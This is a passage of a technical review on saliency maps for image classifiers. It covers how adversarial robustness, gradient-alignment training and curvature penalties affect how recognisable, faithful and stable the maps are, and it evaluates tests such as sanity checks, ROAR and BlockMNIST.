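The manifold account also predicts that too much robustness should spoil the gradient. Even an ideal classifier has to respond when a change really turns a cat into a dog. To test this, Srinivas and colleagues needed an estimate of what a good gradient looks like, and they took it from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. If D(x) is the model's cleaned-up version of an image x and σ is the noise level, then

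(D(x) − x)/σ²

estimates the score, the gradient of the image's log-probability. They compared the score with each classifier's gradient using LPIPS.

On CIFAR-10, the gradients' similarity to the score rose as networks were trained to be more robust, peaked at an intermediate level of robustness and then fell. The most similar gradients came from networks that were accurate and responded little to off-manifold noise. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, excessive robustness again reduced similarity and accuracy. For full-sized ImageNet, the researchers used adversarially trained networks from earlier work, and similarity rose with robustness over the range those networks covered.

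Similarity rose and then fell as the training got stronger. This is better evidence than a steady correlation would be, because similarity should have kept rising if smoother networks always had clearer gradients. The two-input example does not explain the fall, since its rescaled map looks the same whether w is 0.99 or 0.5. A deep network has many useful responses, and strong regularisation may suppress some of them more than others. In the last section, the sparse models dropped an informative wing, which shows how this can happen.

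The comparison uses a single score as a stand-in for the ideal gradient, which by the formula above is the difference between one class's score and a weighted average of all the classes' scores. The researchers also took the classifiers' gradients from the logits, which can change without affecting any prediction. They chose the diffusion models' noise levels to make the scores look as good as possible, but did so before comparing the scores with any classifier. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* later cited the account as the theoretical reason for its use of robust networks.

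### Training gradients towards a target

All these experiments make a network robust and then examine its gradients. Other researchers have instead trained the gradients and then tested robustness. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) first trained a network adversarially and computed its SmoothGrad maps, setting weak values to zero, to use as targets. They then trained a new network on unaltered images with two terms added to the loss, one rewarding a high cosine similarity between the gradient of the true class's logit and the target map, and the other penalising the size of that gradient.

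As a control, they shuffled the pixels of each target map, which keeps the penalty on size but destroys the picture. The table gives the CIFAR-10 networks' accuracy in per cent. The Jacobian penalty, here applied to the logits, uses no target. The attack in the third column has a limit on the Euclidean size of the perturbation, and those in the last two have a limit on the change to each pixel.

| Training | Normal images | Euclidean, 80/255 | Per pixel, 4/255 | Per pixel, 8/255 |
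|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00 | 11.84 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Jacobian penalty | 85.41 | 58.96 | 32.27 | 2.51 |
| Shuffled target | 85.70 | 58.20 | 29.19 | 1.87 |
| Target from ordinary network | 84.39 | 53.84 | 28.00 | 1.84 |
| Target from robust network | 85.69 | 63.71 | 46.64 | 14.25 |
| Adversarial | 90.34 | 75.14 | 59.43 | 25.37 |

The shuffled target gave 89 per cent of the intact target's improvement against the Euclidean attack, 62 per cent against the per-pixel attack at 4/255, and only 13 per cent against the one at 8/255. Smaller gradients could therefore explain most of the robustness to the weakest attack, but very little of the robustness to the strongest. Noack and colleagues also found that networks trained with the Jacobian penalty had smaller gradients than those trained with their own method, but were less robust. When they shuffled more of the target's pixels on MNIST,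 gradient size and accuracy under attack both fell.

It is less clear that the target has to be recognisable. SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary network can pick out parts of an object, such as a bird's head, but as targets they did no better than shuffled maps. The useful targets came from a robust network, so they may have passed on its robustness whatever they looked like. Noack and colleagues reply that SmoothGrad targets gave 14.25 per cent accuracy against the strongest attack, compared with 8.2 per cent for plain gradients from the same robust network. But SmoothGrad averages the gradient over the area around an image, so its maps also contain more information about how the robust network behaves there.

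In *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020) used the boxes and outlines that come with some datasets as rough saliency maps, so they didn't need a robust network. They report that this improved robustness on four datasets and that finer maps helped more.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, also avoided robust networks and trained only on unaltered images. Their loss rewards cosine similarity between each class's logit gradient and a target, and does not penalize the gradient's size. For three of their targets, they subtract the training image from a fixed example of the class, the average of the class, or the example of the class nearest to it. The fourth is a diffusion model's score for the class minus its score without a class. By Bayes' rule, this difference estimates the gradient of log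 p(y|x), the same ideal gradient that Srinivas and colleagues wanted to approximate.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with a Euclidean perturbation budget of 0.5 or a per-pixel budget of 8/255.

| Training | Normal images | Euclidean attack | Per-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target: fixed example | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
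| Target: class average | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| Target: nearest example | 80.65 | 42.12 | 7.51 |
| Target: diffusion scores | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Adversarial, per pixel | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

The diffusion targets made networks nearly as robust to Euclidean attacks as adversarial training did, but lowered normal accuracy more. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, they gave 65.96 per cent accuracy under Euclidean attack, compared with about 46 per cent for adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, they raised accuracy under Euclidean attack from 2.37 to 25.21 per cent. When Ganz and colleagues gave the target more weight in the loss, the networks became more robust and their gradients more closely aligned, judging by the images the gradients produced.

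The diffusion targets may also help by giving the network more information, since it receives ten gradient images as well as a label for each CIFAR-10 photograph. A vision transformer trained this way reached 85.75 per cent accuracy on normal images, compared with 80.51 per cent after ordinary training. The advantage over adversarial training on small datasets may therefore come partly from what the diffusion model has learned about the images.

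### Training maps to stay the same

In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained networks to keep their maps the same when the image changes, rather than to make the maps resemble anything. They used class activation maps, whose values add up to the class's logit. Suppose an image has a logit of 5 for "monkey" and 1 for "fish". To make "fish" win, an attack has to change the two logits by at least 4 in total. The two maps must then also change by at least 4 in total, or an average of 2 per map. If training keeps the total change below 4, the attack cannot succeed.

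At each training step, they searched for the alteration that changed the maps most and penalised that change. On CIFAR-10, this gave 27 per cent accuracy under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8/255, compared with 17 per cent for adversarial training. A variant that used alterations chosen to raise the classification loss reached 29 per cent. These percentages come from only 200 test images, and the adversarially trained network was unusually weak. Aggarwal and colleagues' network reached 47 per cent at the same nominal limit, although under a different test.

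Penalising changes in the map for the true class alone gave 6.5 per cent, about the same as ordinary training. Boopathy and colleagues take this as evidence that the map for the wrong class matters too. Their method makes networks more robust because stable maps imply stable logits, whether or not the maps are recognisable. The result therefore does not support the idea that recognisable gradients cause robustness.

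### Direction, size and cause

Ganz and colleagues emphasise that they train the gradient's direction, regardless of its size, but changing the direction can also change the size. In the two-input example, the ideal gradient is (1, 0), and its cosine similarity with (1, 10) is about 0.1. To raise the similarity to 1 without changing the predictions on the data, c must be 0, which reduces the gradient's norm from about 10 to 1. Ganz and colleagues do not report the size of their networks' gradients, so some of the robustness could come from smaller gradients.

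Their targets may also reduce curvature. If r is the fixed example of a class, the target r − x is the gradient of −½‖x − r‖². A network could match it everywhere by scoring each class by how close the image is to r. The difference between two such scores is a linear function of the image, so its gradient is constant. Real networks also have to classify the images correctly and will match the target only roughly, but the target still favours a smooth function. This may explain why the targets worked so well despite being crude. Each r is an arbitrary image from its class, and r − x looks like two overlaid pictures rather than a clear picture of either.

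Ganz and colleagues showed the combined effect with two-dimensional data, placing two classes in alternating clusters along a line. They trained one network normally and another with nearest-example targets, which point along the line. Both classified the test points perfectly. An attack too small to move points into the other class's clusters reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero and the other network's to 75.5 per cent. The ordinary network's decision boundary ran close to the line, and training with the targets moved the boundary away.

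These results show that changing gradients can make a network robust, but they don't show that recognisability is the cause. A gradient determines the response to small changes, so removing its off-manifold part must make the network less sensitive to small off-manifold noise. Adversarial training acts on the sensitivity and gradient targets act on the gradient, but both may lead to the same result. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' failed attempt at edge alignment, the map followed visible outlines but the network was not robust, which also counts against recognisability as the cause.

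A more direct test would change the gradient's direction while holding its size constant. *Persistent Classification* (2024) describes a suitable measure, the norm of the gradient divided by the norm of its projection onto an estimated manifold. This ratio is about 10 for (1, 10) and 1 for (1, 0), and it does not change when the whole gradient is rescaled. The paper also adds a manifold term to the training loss, and it shows an example in which an attack on a network trained for manifold alignment turns a handwritten 2 into a 3. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) proposes comparing networks that have such alignment built in with networks made robust by other means. That comparison would also need to match the networks' gradient norms to separate the effect of direction from that of size.

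A gradient can lie exactly along the manifold and still be unrecognisable. Brightening a photograph slightly gives another natural photograph, so a uniform change in brightness lies along the manifold. If a network tells day from night by average brightness, its gradient is that change, and its saliency map is uniform, with nothing to recognise. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesise that gradients are perceptually aligned exactly when they lie on the signal manifold. Their hypothesis therefore needs a further condition, that the features distinguishing the classes have a visible shape.

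## Whether clearer maps show what the model uses

A saliency map can be recognisable without containing any information about the model, just as an edge map can. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found that the output of an edge detector was strikingly similar to the maps of several popular methods. They therefore proposed that, at a minimum, a network's map should change if the network changes completely.

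### Randomising the weights and the labels

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" computed a map for a trained network, replaced the top layer's weights with random numbers and computed the map again. It then worked down through the layers until the whole network was random, which took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet. A second test compared the maps of two networks, one trained on the correct labels and the other on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise.

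Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were random, and they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit after the model was trained on shuffled labels. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, also failed.

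For integrated gradients and the product of gradient and image, randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the scores, but the bird in the photograph remained visible because both methods multiply by the image. For example, when a digit is on a black background, the product is zero everywhere in the background whatever the gradient is, so the digit stands out even if the gradient is pure noise.

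Passing these tests is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a map of random noise generated from the network's weights would also pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirms that methods that don't modify the gradients respond to random weights, but suggests that this may be partly because random weights make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results also depend on the data. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation did as well as plain gradients on the checks, so the paper finds no reason in them to prefer either method.

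Even a plain gradient can follow edges in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that slides one small filter over the image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness 1 on the left and 2 on the right, and the untrained filter has weights (1, 1, −1.4). The filter's output is positive everywhere except at the last dark pixel, where it is 1 + 1 − 2.8 = −0.8 and ReLU sets it to zero. Away from the edge, the derivative for every pixel is 1 + 1 − 1.4 = 0.6. For the last two dark pixels and the first bright one, the derivatives are −0.4, −0.4 and 2.0, so the edge shows up in the map.

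### Maps that reconstruct the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why guided backpropagation gives such clear maps. The paper proves that in a network with one convolutional layer and enough random filters, the map from guided backpropagation is approximately the input image, whichever class the researcher chooses.

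A patch of two pixels with values (3, 4) shows how this happens. The filters (1, 0) and (−0.28, 0.96) are mirror images about the direction of the patch. They are equally likely to occur at random, and both respond to the patch with a value of 3. Their sum is (0.72, 0.96), which points in the same direction as the patch. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive contributions from filters that respond to the patch, so the filters add up to a copy of it. In a plain gradient, the random weights in the next layer are negative as often as positive, so the filters' contributions cancel and leave noise.

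DeconvNet, an older method, also reconstructs the image if the network contains max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small area. The reconstruction is partial in a trained network because the convolutional layers filter out patches without certain patterns, such as edges. The later layers combine these patterns into a decision, but when Nie and colleagues randomised those layers in a trained VGG-16, the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

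They also compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The plain gradient maps changed far more between classes than the maps from either reconstruction method. The clear maps of adversarially trained networks in earlier sections are mostly plain gradients, so this kind of reconstruction cannot explain their clarity.

### Adding the same function to every logit

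The objection that Srinivas and Fleuret raise against logit maps follows from the softmax formula. When every logit gains the same function g(x), the probability of class c becomes

exp(z_c + g) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ + g) = exp(g) exp(z_c) / (exp(g) Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)) = y_c

so it does not change. The gradient of the logit becomes ∇z_c + ∇g, while the gradient of the log-probability becomes

∇z_c + ∇g − Σᵢ yᵢ (∇zᵢ + ∇g)

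Since the probabilities yᵢ add up to 1, the two ∇g terms cancel and the gradient is unchanged. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, such a change to VGG19 also altered Grad-CAM. For one image, the changed network's logit heatmap highlighted the upper left corner, while its probability heatmap still highlighted lines on the grass.

A penalty on the loss gradient does not limit a term that is added equally to all logits. Suppose two logits are 2x and −x. Adding 100x to both gives 102x and 99x but leaves the loss gradient, and so the penalty, unchanged. Adversarial training does not limit the shared term either, because its attacks also work through the loss. A penalty on the gradients of the logits would increase, since the sum of the squared slopes rises from 5 to 20,205.

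Ordinary training does not directly favour any particular value for the part shared by all the logits, because the derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits add up to zero. They are yᵢ for each wrong class and y_c − 1 for the right one, where y is the predicted probability. Weight decay discourages a very large shared part but does not remove it. Researchers can keep the shared part out of saliency maps by drawing them from the log-probability, the loss or the difference between two logits.

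Srinivas and Fleuret add a tiny but rapidly varying sine wave to the loss to show that models with similar losses can have very different loss gradients. A gradient penalty discourages this because the wave makes the gradient larger. Smoother training thus limits the distortions that affect loss maps, but not all of those that affect logit maps.

### Logits as a model of the images

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that they often show recognisable features. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the logits also describe how probable images are. They define the joint probability of an image x and a class i as

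p(x, i) = exp(zᵢ(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the total 1. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives back the softmax, so this density model is consistent with the classifier. If all classes are equally common, ∇zᵢ is the gradient of log p(x|i), the change that would make the image more typical of class i. Adding g to the logits changes which images the model treats as probable but not how it classifies them.

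A logit map can therefore show what a class looks like instead of what distinguishes it from other classes. In the last section's example of birds and planes, the logit map would mark the sky pixel that the log-probability map leaves blank.

To test the idea, the researchers trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Score matching trains the logit gradients to agree with the density of the real images, and anti-score-matching does the opposite. They then altered random images by following each network's logit gradients, and measured how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class in the resulting images.

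| Training | Accuracy (%) | Generated images recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| Score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60 | 80.07 |

The networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty also had the clearest maps. This supports a link between the implicit density and recognisable gradients. However, the gradient penalty gave the best generated images even though it does not include the density, and Srinivas and Fleuret could not explain why. They advise against using logit gradients to interpret a classifier, because the gradients can show clearly what the images look like without explaining the classifier's decision.

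### Removing pixels with ROAR and ROAD

Tests that remove a map's highest-ranked pixels have the problem mentioned in the first section, that a network may fail merely because the altered images are unlike its training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR), the method behind Kim and colleagues' pixel tests in the last section, to deal with this:

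1. Train a network and compute its map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels, such as 30 per cent, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, then repeat with other shares.

The new network was trained on images with such holes, so a fall in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels contained useful information. The researchers trained five new networks for each method and share of pixels removed, to average out chance differences.

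Retraining creates a different problem, because the new network can learn features that the original ignored. Suppose a network recognises birds only by their beaks, and its map correctly marks only the beak. Once the beak is removed, a new network can learn to use the wing, so accuracy barely falls and the faithful map gets a poor score. The ROAR paper notes that accuracy may not fall until all redundant features are gone. The new network can also learn to tell classes apart by where pixels were removed, for example if the map always marks the top of the image for cats and the bottom for dogs.

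ROAD (remove and debias), a later variant, makes the holes harder to detect by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This makes the images less unnatural, so the original network can be tested without retraining, which also saves a lot of computation.

Neither ROAR nor ROAD reliably measures how much a map reveals about the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) blurred maps without using the network or the images. Such blurring cannot add information about the network, by the data processing inequality, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing one method's maps improved their ROAR result on CIFAR-10.

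The shape of the holes explains much of this. On photographs of 200 bird species, Song and colleagues removed half of each image, as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. The retrained networks were 71 per cent accurate with scattered holes and 28 per cent accurate with the rectangle. Scattered holes leave the surrounding pixels intact, while a rectangle can hide the bird's whole head. Smoother networks often have maps with less fine detail, so they may do better on these tests merely because their highest-ranked pixels lie close together.

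### DiffROAR on ordinary and robust networks

In the original ROAR experiments, plain gradients ranked pixels no better than chance. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compared the top of the ranking with the bottom. They keep only the top k per cent of pixels in every image, set the rest to zero, and train a new network on the result. They do the same with the bottom k per cent, and define

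DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k per cent − accuracy with the bottom k per cent

A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that pixels with small gradients are more useful for classification than those with large gradients. The model x₁ + 10x₂ from the last section gets a negative score because x₂ has the larger gradient but is always 0 in the data. With two equally common classes, keeping x₂ alone gives 50 per cent accuracy and keeping x₁ alone gives 100, so DiffROAR is −50 points. If a gradient penalty removes x₂ from the model, the score rises to +50, although the model's predictions on real data don't change.

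Shah and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever they kept less than about 40 per cent of the pixels. This fits Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' later finding that an ordinary network's largest gradients tend to lie in flat areas. For simpler networks without convolutions, ranking pixels by gradient did about as well as ranking them at random on Fashion MNIST, and better on images of house numbers.

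Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and larger training budgets raised the scores. With 20 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pixels, three other convolutional architectures scored about −5, 2 and 1 points after ordinary training, and about 15 after adversarial training. Loss gradients and logit gradients gave similar results, so the parts shared by all logits are unlikely to explain the difference. Without retraining, however, the results varied between architectures.

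In Gong and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, most of the gain in DiffROAR disappeared as the penalty on absolute values grew stronger. The two studies used different networks and training methods, but stronger smoothing does not seem to help in every setting.

A positive DiffROAR score shows that a map ranks useful pixels above less useful ones, but a map can do this without any information about the network. A fixed central map, like the baselines described earlier, would probably score above zero on most photographs. Shah and colleagues partly controlled for this with a linear model's ranking, which is the same for every image. The main limitation they name is the assumption that retrained networks learn the same features as the original.

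### Images with an irrelevant half

Shah and colleagues avoided this assumption by building BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the relevant half of each image is known. One half contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same in every image. The digit is randomly placed in the top or bottom half. Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks classified 99.99 per cent of test images correctly, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions.

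The ordinary networks' gradients nevertheless highlighted both halves, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When the researchers trained ordinary networks on images in which the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. This suggests that an ordinary network's map highlights where the digit appears in other images as well as where it is in the current one, which the researchers call feature leakage. They saw the same pattern with other digits and with all ten classes. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation also showed leakage in ordinary networks.

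They also tested whether the ordinary networks' poor gradients were left over from the random starting weights, as in the two-input model above. On four standard datasets, the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before training and uncorrelated with them. Training therefore seems to produce the misleading parts of the map.

Their theory uses a simplified dataset. In its simplest form, each example has ten inputs, and one of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the class. All others are 0. An obvious classifier is the sum of the first five inputs:

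s(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

Its gradient is 1 for each of these inputs and 0 for the other five, so its map does not show which input contains the signal. If gradient descent converges on a very wide network with one hidden layer, it leads to a classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes. Shah and colleagues prove that one such classifier has this kind of gradient. The proof also covers inputs with a little noise, but it does not rule out other classifiers with the same margin and different maps.

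For adversarial training, they have only a conjecture. Up to a constant factor, the classifier they propose is

t(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(3xᵢ − 1) − ReLU(−3xᵢ − 1)]

where the sum covers the first five inputs. Each term stays at zero until its input exceeds 1/3 in size. If x₃ is 1 and the other inputs are 0, the gradient is 3 for x₃ and 0 elsewhere, so the map marks only the signal. An attack that lowers every input by 0.35 reduces s from 1 to −0.75 and changes its decision. It reduces t from 2 to 0.75, and the decision stays the same. In an experiment with this attack budget, the adversarially trained network's gradient did mark only the signal.

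The conjecture that t has the largest margin for budgets close to 0.5 can't be right for ten inputs. At a budget of 0.45, the attack reduces t to −0.75, so t makes a mistake that a similar classifier with thresholds of 1/2 would avoid. That classifier's map also marks only the signal, so the explanation may still hold even though the formula needs correcting.

### What a clear map leaves out

One interpretation of a clear map from a smoother model is that the model relies on more recognisable features. For example, the classifier t ignores small values in the four empty positions, while s responds to them. Similarly, Zhang and Zhu found that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and less on fine detail in photographs.

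On the other reading, the cleaner map omits some of what the model relies on. In the example where x₃ is 1, setting x₁ to −1 puts a signal for the opposite class in an empty position. Both s and t then fall to 0, so neither classifier favors a class. Before the change, the gradient at x₁ was 1 for s but 0 for t. The cleaner map, from t, leaves out the dependence on x₁ because t responds only to a large change there.

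Whether the ordinary map is wrong depends on what it is meant to show. In a BlockMNIST image, drawing a digit in the half that holds only a square pattern might well change the prediction, and a gradient that marks this half may be picking up that possibility. Shah and colleagues accept that this seems natural in hindsight, but reply that people use saliency maps to find the parts of an image that led to the prediction, and would wrongly conclude that the square pattern mattered. Researchers can test what a clear map leaves out by visibly changing unmarked areas, such as by replacing the background or adding a second object, and seeing whether the prediction changes.

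On either reading, the map explains the retrained network, not the original. Aggarwal and colleagues' ordinary and most robust CIFAR-10 networks differed in accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so they gave different answers for at least that share of the test images.

One experiment suggests that maps from a smoother network can be useful for an ordinary one. Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the lowest-ranked pixels in CIFAR-100 images with the image's average value and measured the ordinary network's accuracy. Accuracy stayed higher when the ranking came from the gradient-penalised network than when it came from the ordinary network's own gradients, so the two networks may treat many of the same pixels as unimportant. Another possible explanation is that the smoother network's ranking removed connected areas of background, while the ordinary network's removed scattered pixels and so created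 the fine noise to which ordinary networks are especially sensitive. Comparing both rankings with an edge map or a blurred map would help separate these explanations. Without such a test on the ordinary network, a clear map from the smoother one is only a guess about what the ordinary network uses.

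## Stability of the maps and ratings by people

A saliency map is hard to use if an invisible change to the photograph produces a very different map. The reader cannot tell which map to act on, even if the prediction is the same and each map correctly shows the gradient at its own image. Training for smoother gradients could improve stability more directly than it improves recognisability, because stability depends on how fast the gradient changes between nearby images.

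### Attacks on the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small changes to an image that alter its saliency map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly, and changed each pixel value by up to 8 levels. One version of the attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and another moves the high scores into a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they shifted the high scores to a cloud above the truck, and the network still classified the image as "trailer truck".

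The search needs the network's second derivatives, so the researchers replaced ReLU with softplus while computing the alteration. The altered images also worked against the original ReLU network.

Random noise changed the maps considerably, even without an attack. When the researchers randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 levels, less than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. This held for plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's internal responses with those for a reference image. The maps still kept some of their information, since two random selections of 1,000 pixels from a 224 by 224 image would share only about 2 per cent.

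Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between the two maps to the network, not to the saliency methods. The gradient is correct at both images, but the network's sensitivities differ. If they are right, training the network differently is the more lasting remedy.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the map they wanted to produce. They altered the image x into x′ by minimising

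‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here h is the map, t is the target map, g is the network's output, and γ sets how strongly the method penalises changes in the output. In one example, the attack gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, and in another it made the map spell out a sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated. The attack worked on six attribution methods, with 100 ImageNet photographs for each. VGG-16, the network under attack, kept its classification every time, and its output typically changed by only about 0.001, so a user who checked the class and the probabilities would notice nothing. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* shows that someone who controls the model can manipulate it instead of the image.

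### Curvature of the output surface

Dombrowski and colleagues explain their attack with geometry. All images that produce the same network output form a surface, and the gradient is at right angles to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction without changing the output.

Suppose a model has two inputs and outputs their distance from the origin. At (0.01, 0) the output is 0.01 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the map marks only the first input. At (0, 0.01) the output is the same, but the map marks only the second input. The gradient turns 90 degrees along the quarter circle between these points, which is 0.016 long. On a circle of radius 1, a step of the same length turns the gradient by less than one degree. A circle's curvature is 1 divided by its radius, so it is 100 for the small circle and 1 for the large one.

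The paper proves that the gradient's direction changes by at most the largest curvature times the length of the path along the surface. For softplus networks, this curvature is at most a constant times β, the number that sets how sharply the activation function bends. As β grows, the bend sharpens and softplus approaches ReLU.

Smaller gradients do not necessarily make saliency maps more stable. If all the derivatives shrink by the same factor, the surfaces of equal output keep their shape, and the rescaled map is as easy to attack as before.

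The 2019 paper's remedy leaves the trained network unchanged and computes the map from a copy in which softplus with a β of about 1 replaces ReLU. As the researchers lowered β, the maps of manipulated images returned to the original maps, and attacks designed against the smoothed maps were also less successful. They prove that, for a network with one layer, replacing ReLU this way is nearly the same as using SmoothGrad with unlimited noisy copies. It needs only one backward pass, while SmoothGrad usually needs 10 to 50. Both methods have the drawback of describing a smoother function than the deployed network.

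### Training for low curvature

In a second paper, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues moved the smoothing into training. They start from the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the output with respect to the pixels. If its norm never exceeds H*, the gradient changes between two images by at most H* times the length of the path between them.

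This suggests three ways to train. The first adds the squared Hessian norm to the loss. Computing the full Hessian would take one backward pass per pixel, so the researchers estimated the norm instead. They took the dot product of the gradient and a random vector, differentiated it, and squared the length of the resulting vector, which gives the right value on average. The other two methods are weight decay and softplus activations, because smaller weights and a smaller β both reduce the upper bound on the Hessian norm. To test stability on CIFAR-10, the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.5 per cent of the pixel range and measured the correlation between the saliency maps before and after. Each method made the maps more stable, and combining all three worked best.

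The Hessian shrinks whenever the gradient does, so a small Hessian can simply mean that the output is flat. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the norm of the Hessian by the norm of the gradient. For a small step, the gradient's relative change is at most about this normalised curvature times the length of the step.

Their method never computes the Hessian during training. It uses a version of softplus that passes through zero, and the network learns a β for each layer. A penalty keeps the β values low, and other constraints limit how much each layer can stretch its input. The table compares ResNet18s on CIFAR-100. The attack could change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.2, and the last column gives the training time per pass through the data.

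| Training | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 270.9 | 77.4 | 16.1 | 100 |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 69.5 | 77.3 | 17.7 | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89.5 | 77.2 | 38.1 | 270 |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25.3 | 77.3 | 42.7 | 350 |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 63.8 | 77.0 | 45.0 | 500 |

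"Smooth" can mean that the gradient changes slowly between nearby inputs or that it is small, and the second row shows the first without the second. Low-curvature training cut the curvature by three quarters but left the gradient as large as before, and the network was hardly more robust. A network can therefore have stable gradients without being robust. The gradient penalty reduced curvature by two thirds, an effect that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later found on ImageNet too. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that this happens because part of the loss's Hessian depends directly on the gradients, so shrinking the gradients also shrinks that part.

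With the average curvatures in the table, a step of length 0.001 could change the gradient by about 27 per cent in the ordinary network and 2.5 per cent in the network with both penalties. The measurements agree with this, as gradients were about ten times more stable in the network with both penalties. But the researchers tested random noise with a length of at most 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about half a brightness level per value in a CIFAR image, far less than the 8 levels Ghorbani and colleagues allowed. The result is therefore good evidence that the gradients are stable under tiny disturbances, but it is weak evidence about deliberate attacks on the map.

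Adversarial training can also protect maps against such attacks. In examples from *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, an attack made an ordinary network's map almost unrecognizable but changed an adversarially trained network's map much less. The paper's bird experiment suggests that maps can become more stable without becoming more like human attention.

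### Training for a stable ranking

Many users look only at the highest-scoring pixels, so a map may seem unstable even if its scores barely change. If two pixels score 0.50 and 0.49, a change of 0.01 in each can reverse their order, while scores of 0.50 and 0.30 would have to change by more than 0.10 each. Lower curvature limits how much the scores change but does not widen the gap between them.

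*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) therefore introduces R2ET, a method that trains networks to keep the ranking of features stable. The paper compares it with weight decay, adversarial training and several penalties on the Hessian, including one on its largest eigenvalue, which measures the greatest curvature in any direction. Boopathy and colleagues' method, described earlier, also uses the maps during training, but it penalises changes in their values and is mainly meant to make predictions robust.

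A stable ranking of pixels is useful only if the order is meaningful. If a network depends equally on two pixels, a training method that forces a gap between their scores makes the network depend on one more than the other.

### A bound for one layer

Low-curvature methods target the second derivatives directly. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, published in March 2026, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi ask whether adversarial training makes maps stable as well as sparse. They begin with a one-layer model, f(x) = H(w·x), where w is the list of weights and H is the activation function. Its gradient is H′(w·x)w. For two images x and x′, the gradients therefore differ by

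|H′(w·x′) − H′(w·x)| ‖w‖

By the mean-value theorem, the difference between the two slopes is H″ at some intermediate point times w·x′ − w·x. The size of w·(x′ − x) is at most ‖w‖ ‖x′ − x‖, so the change in the gradient is at most

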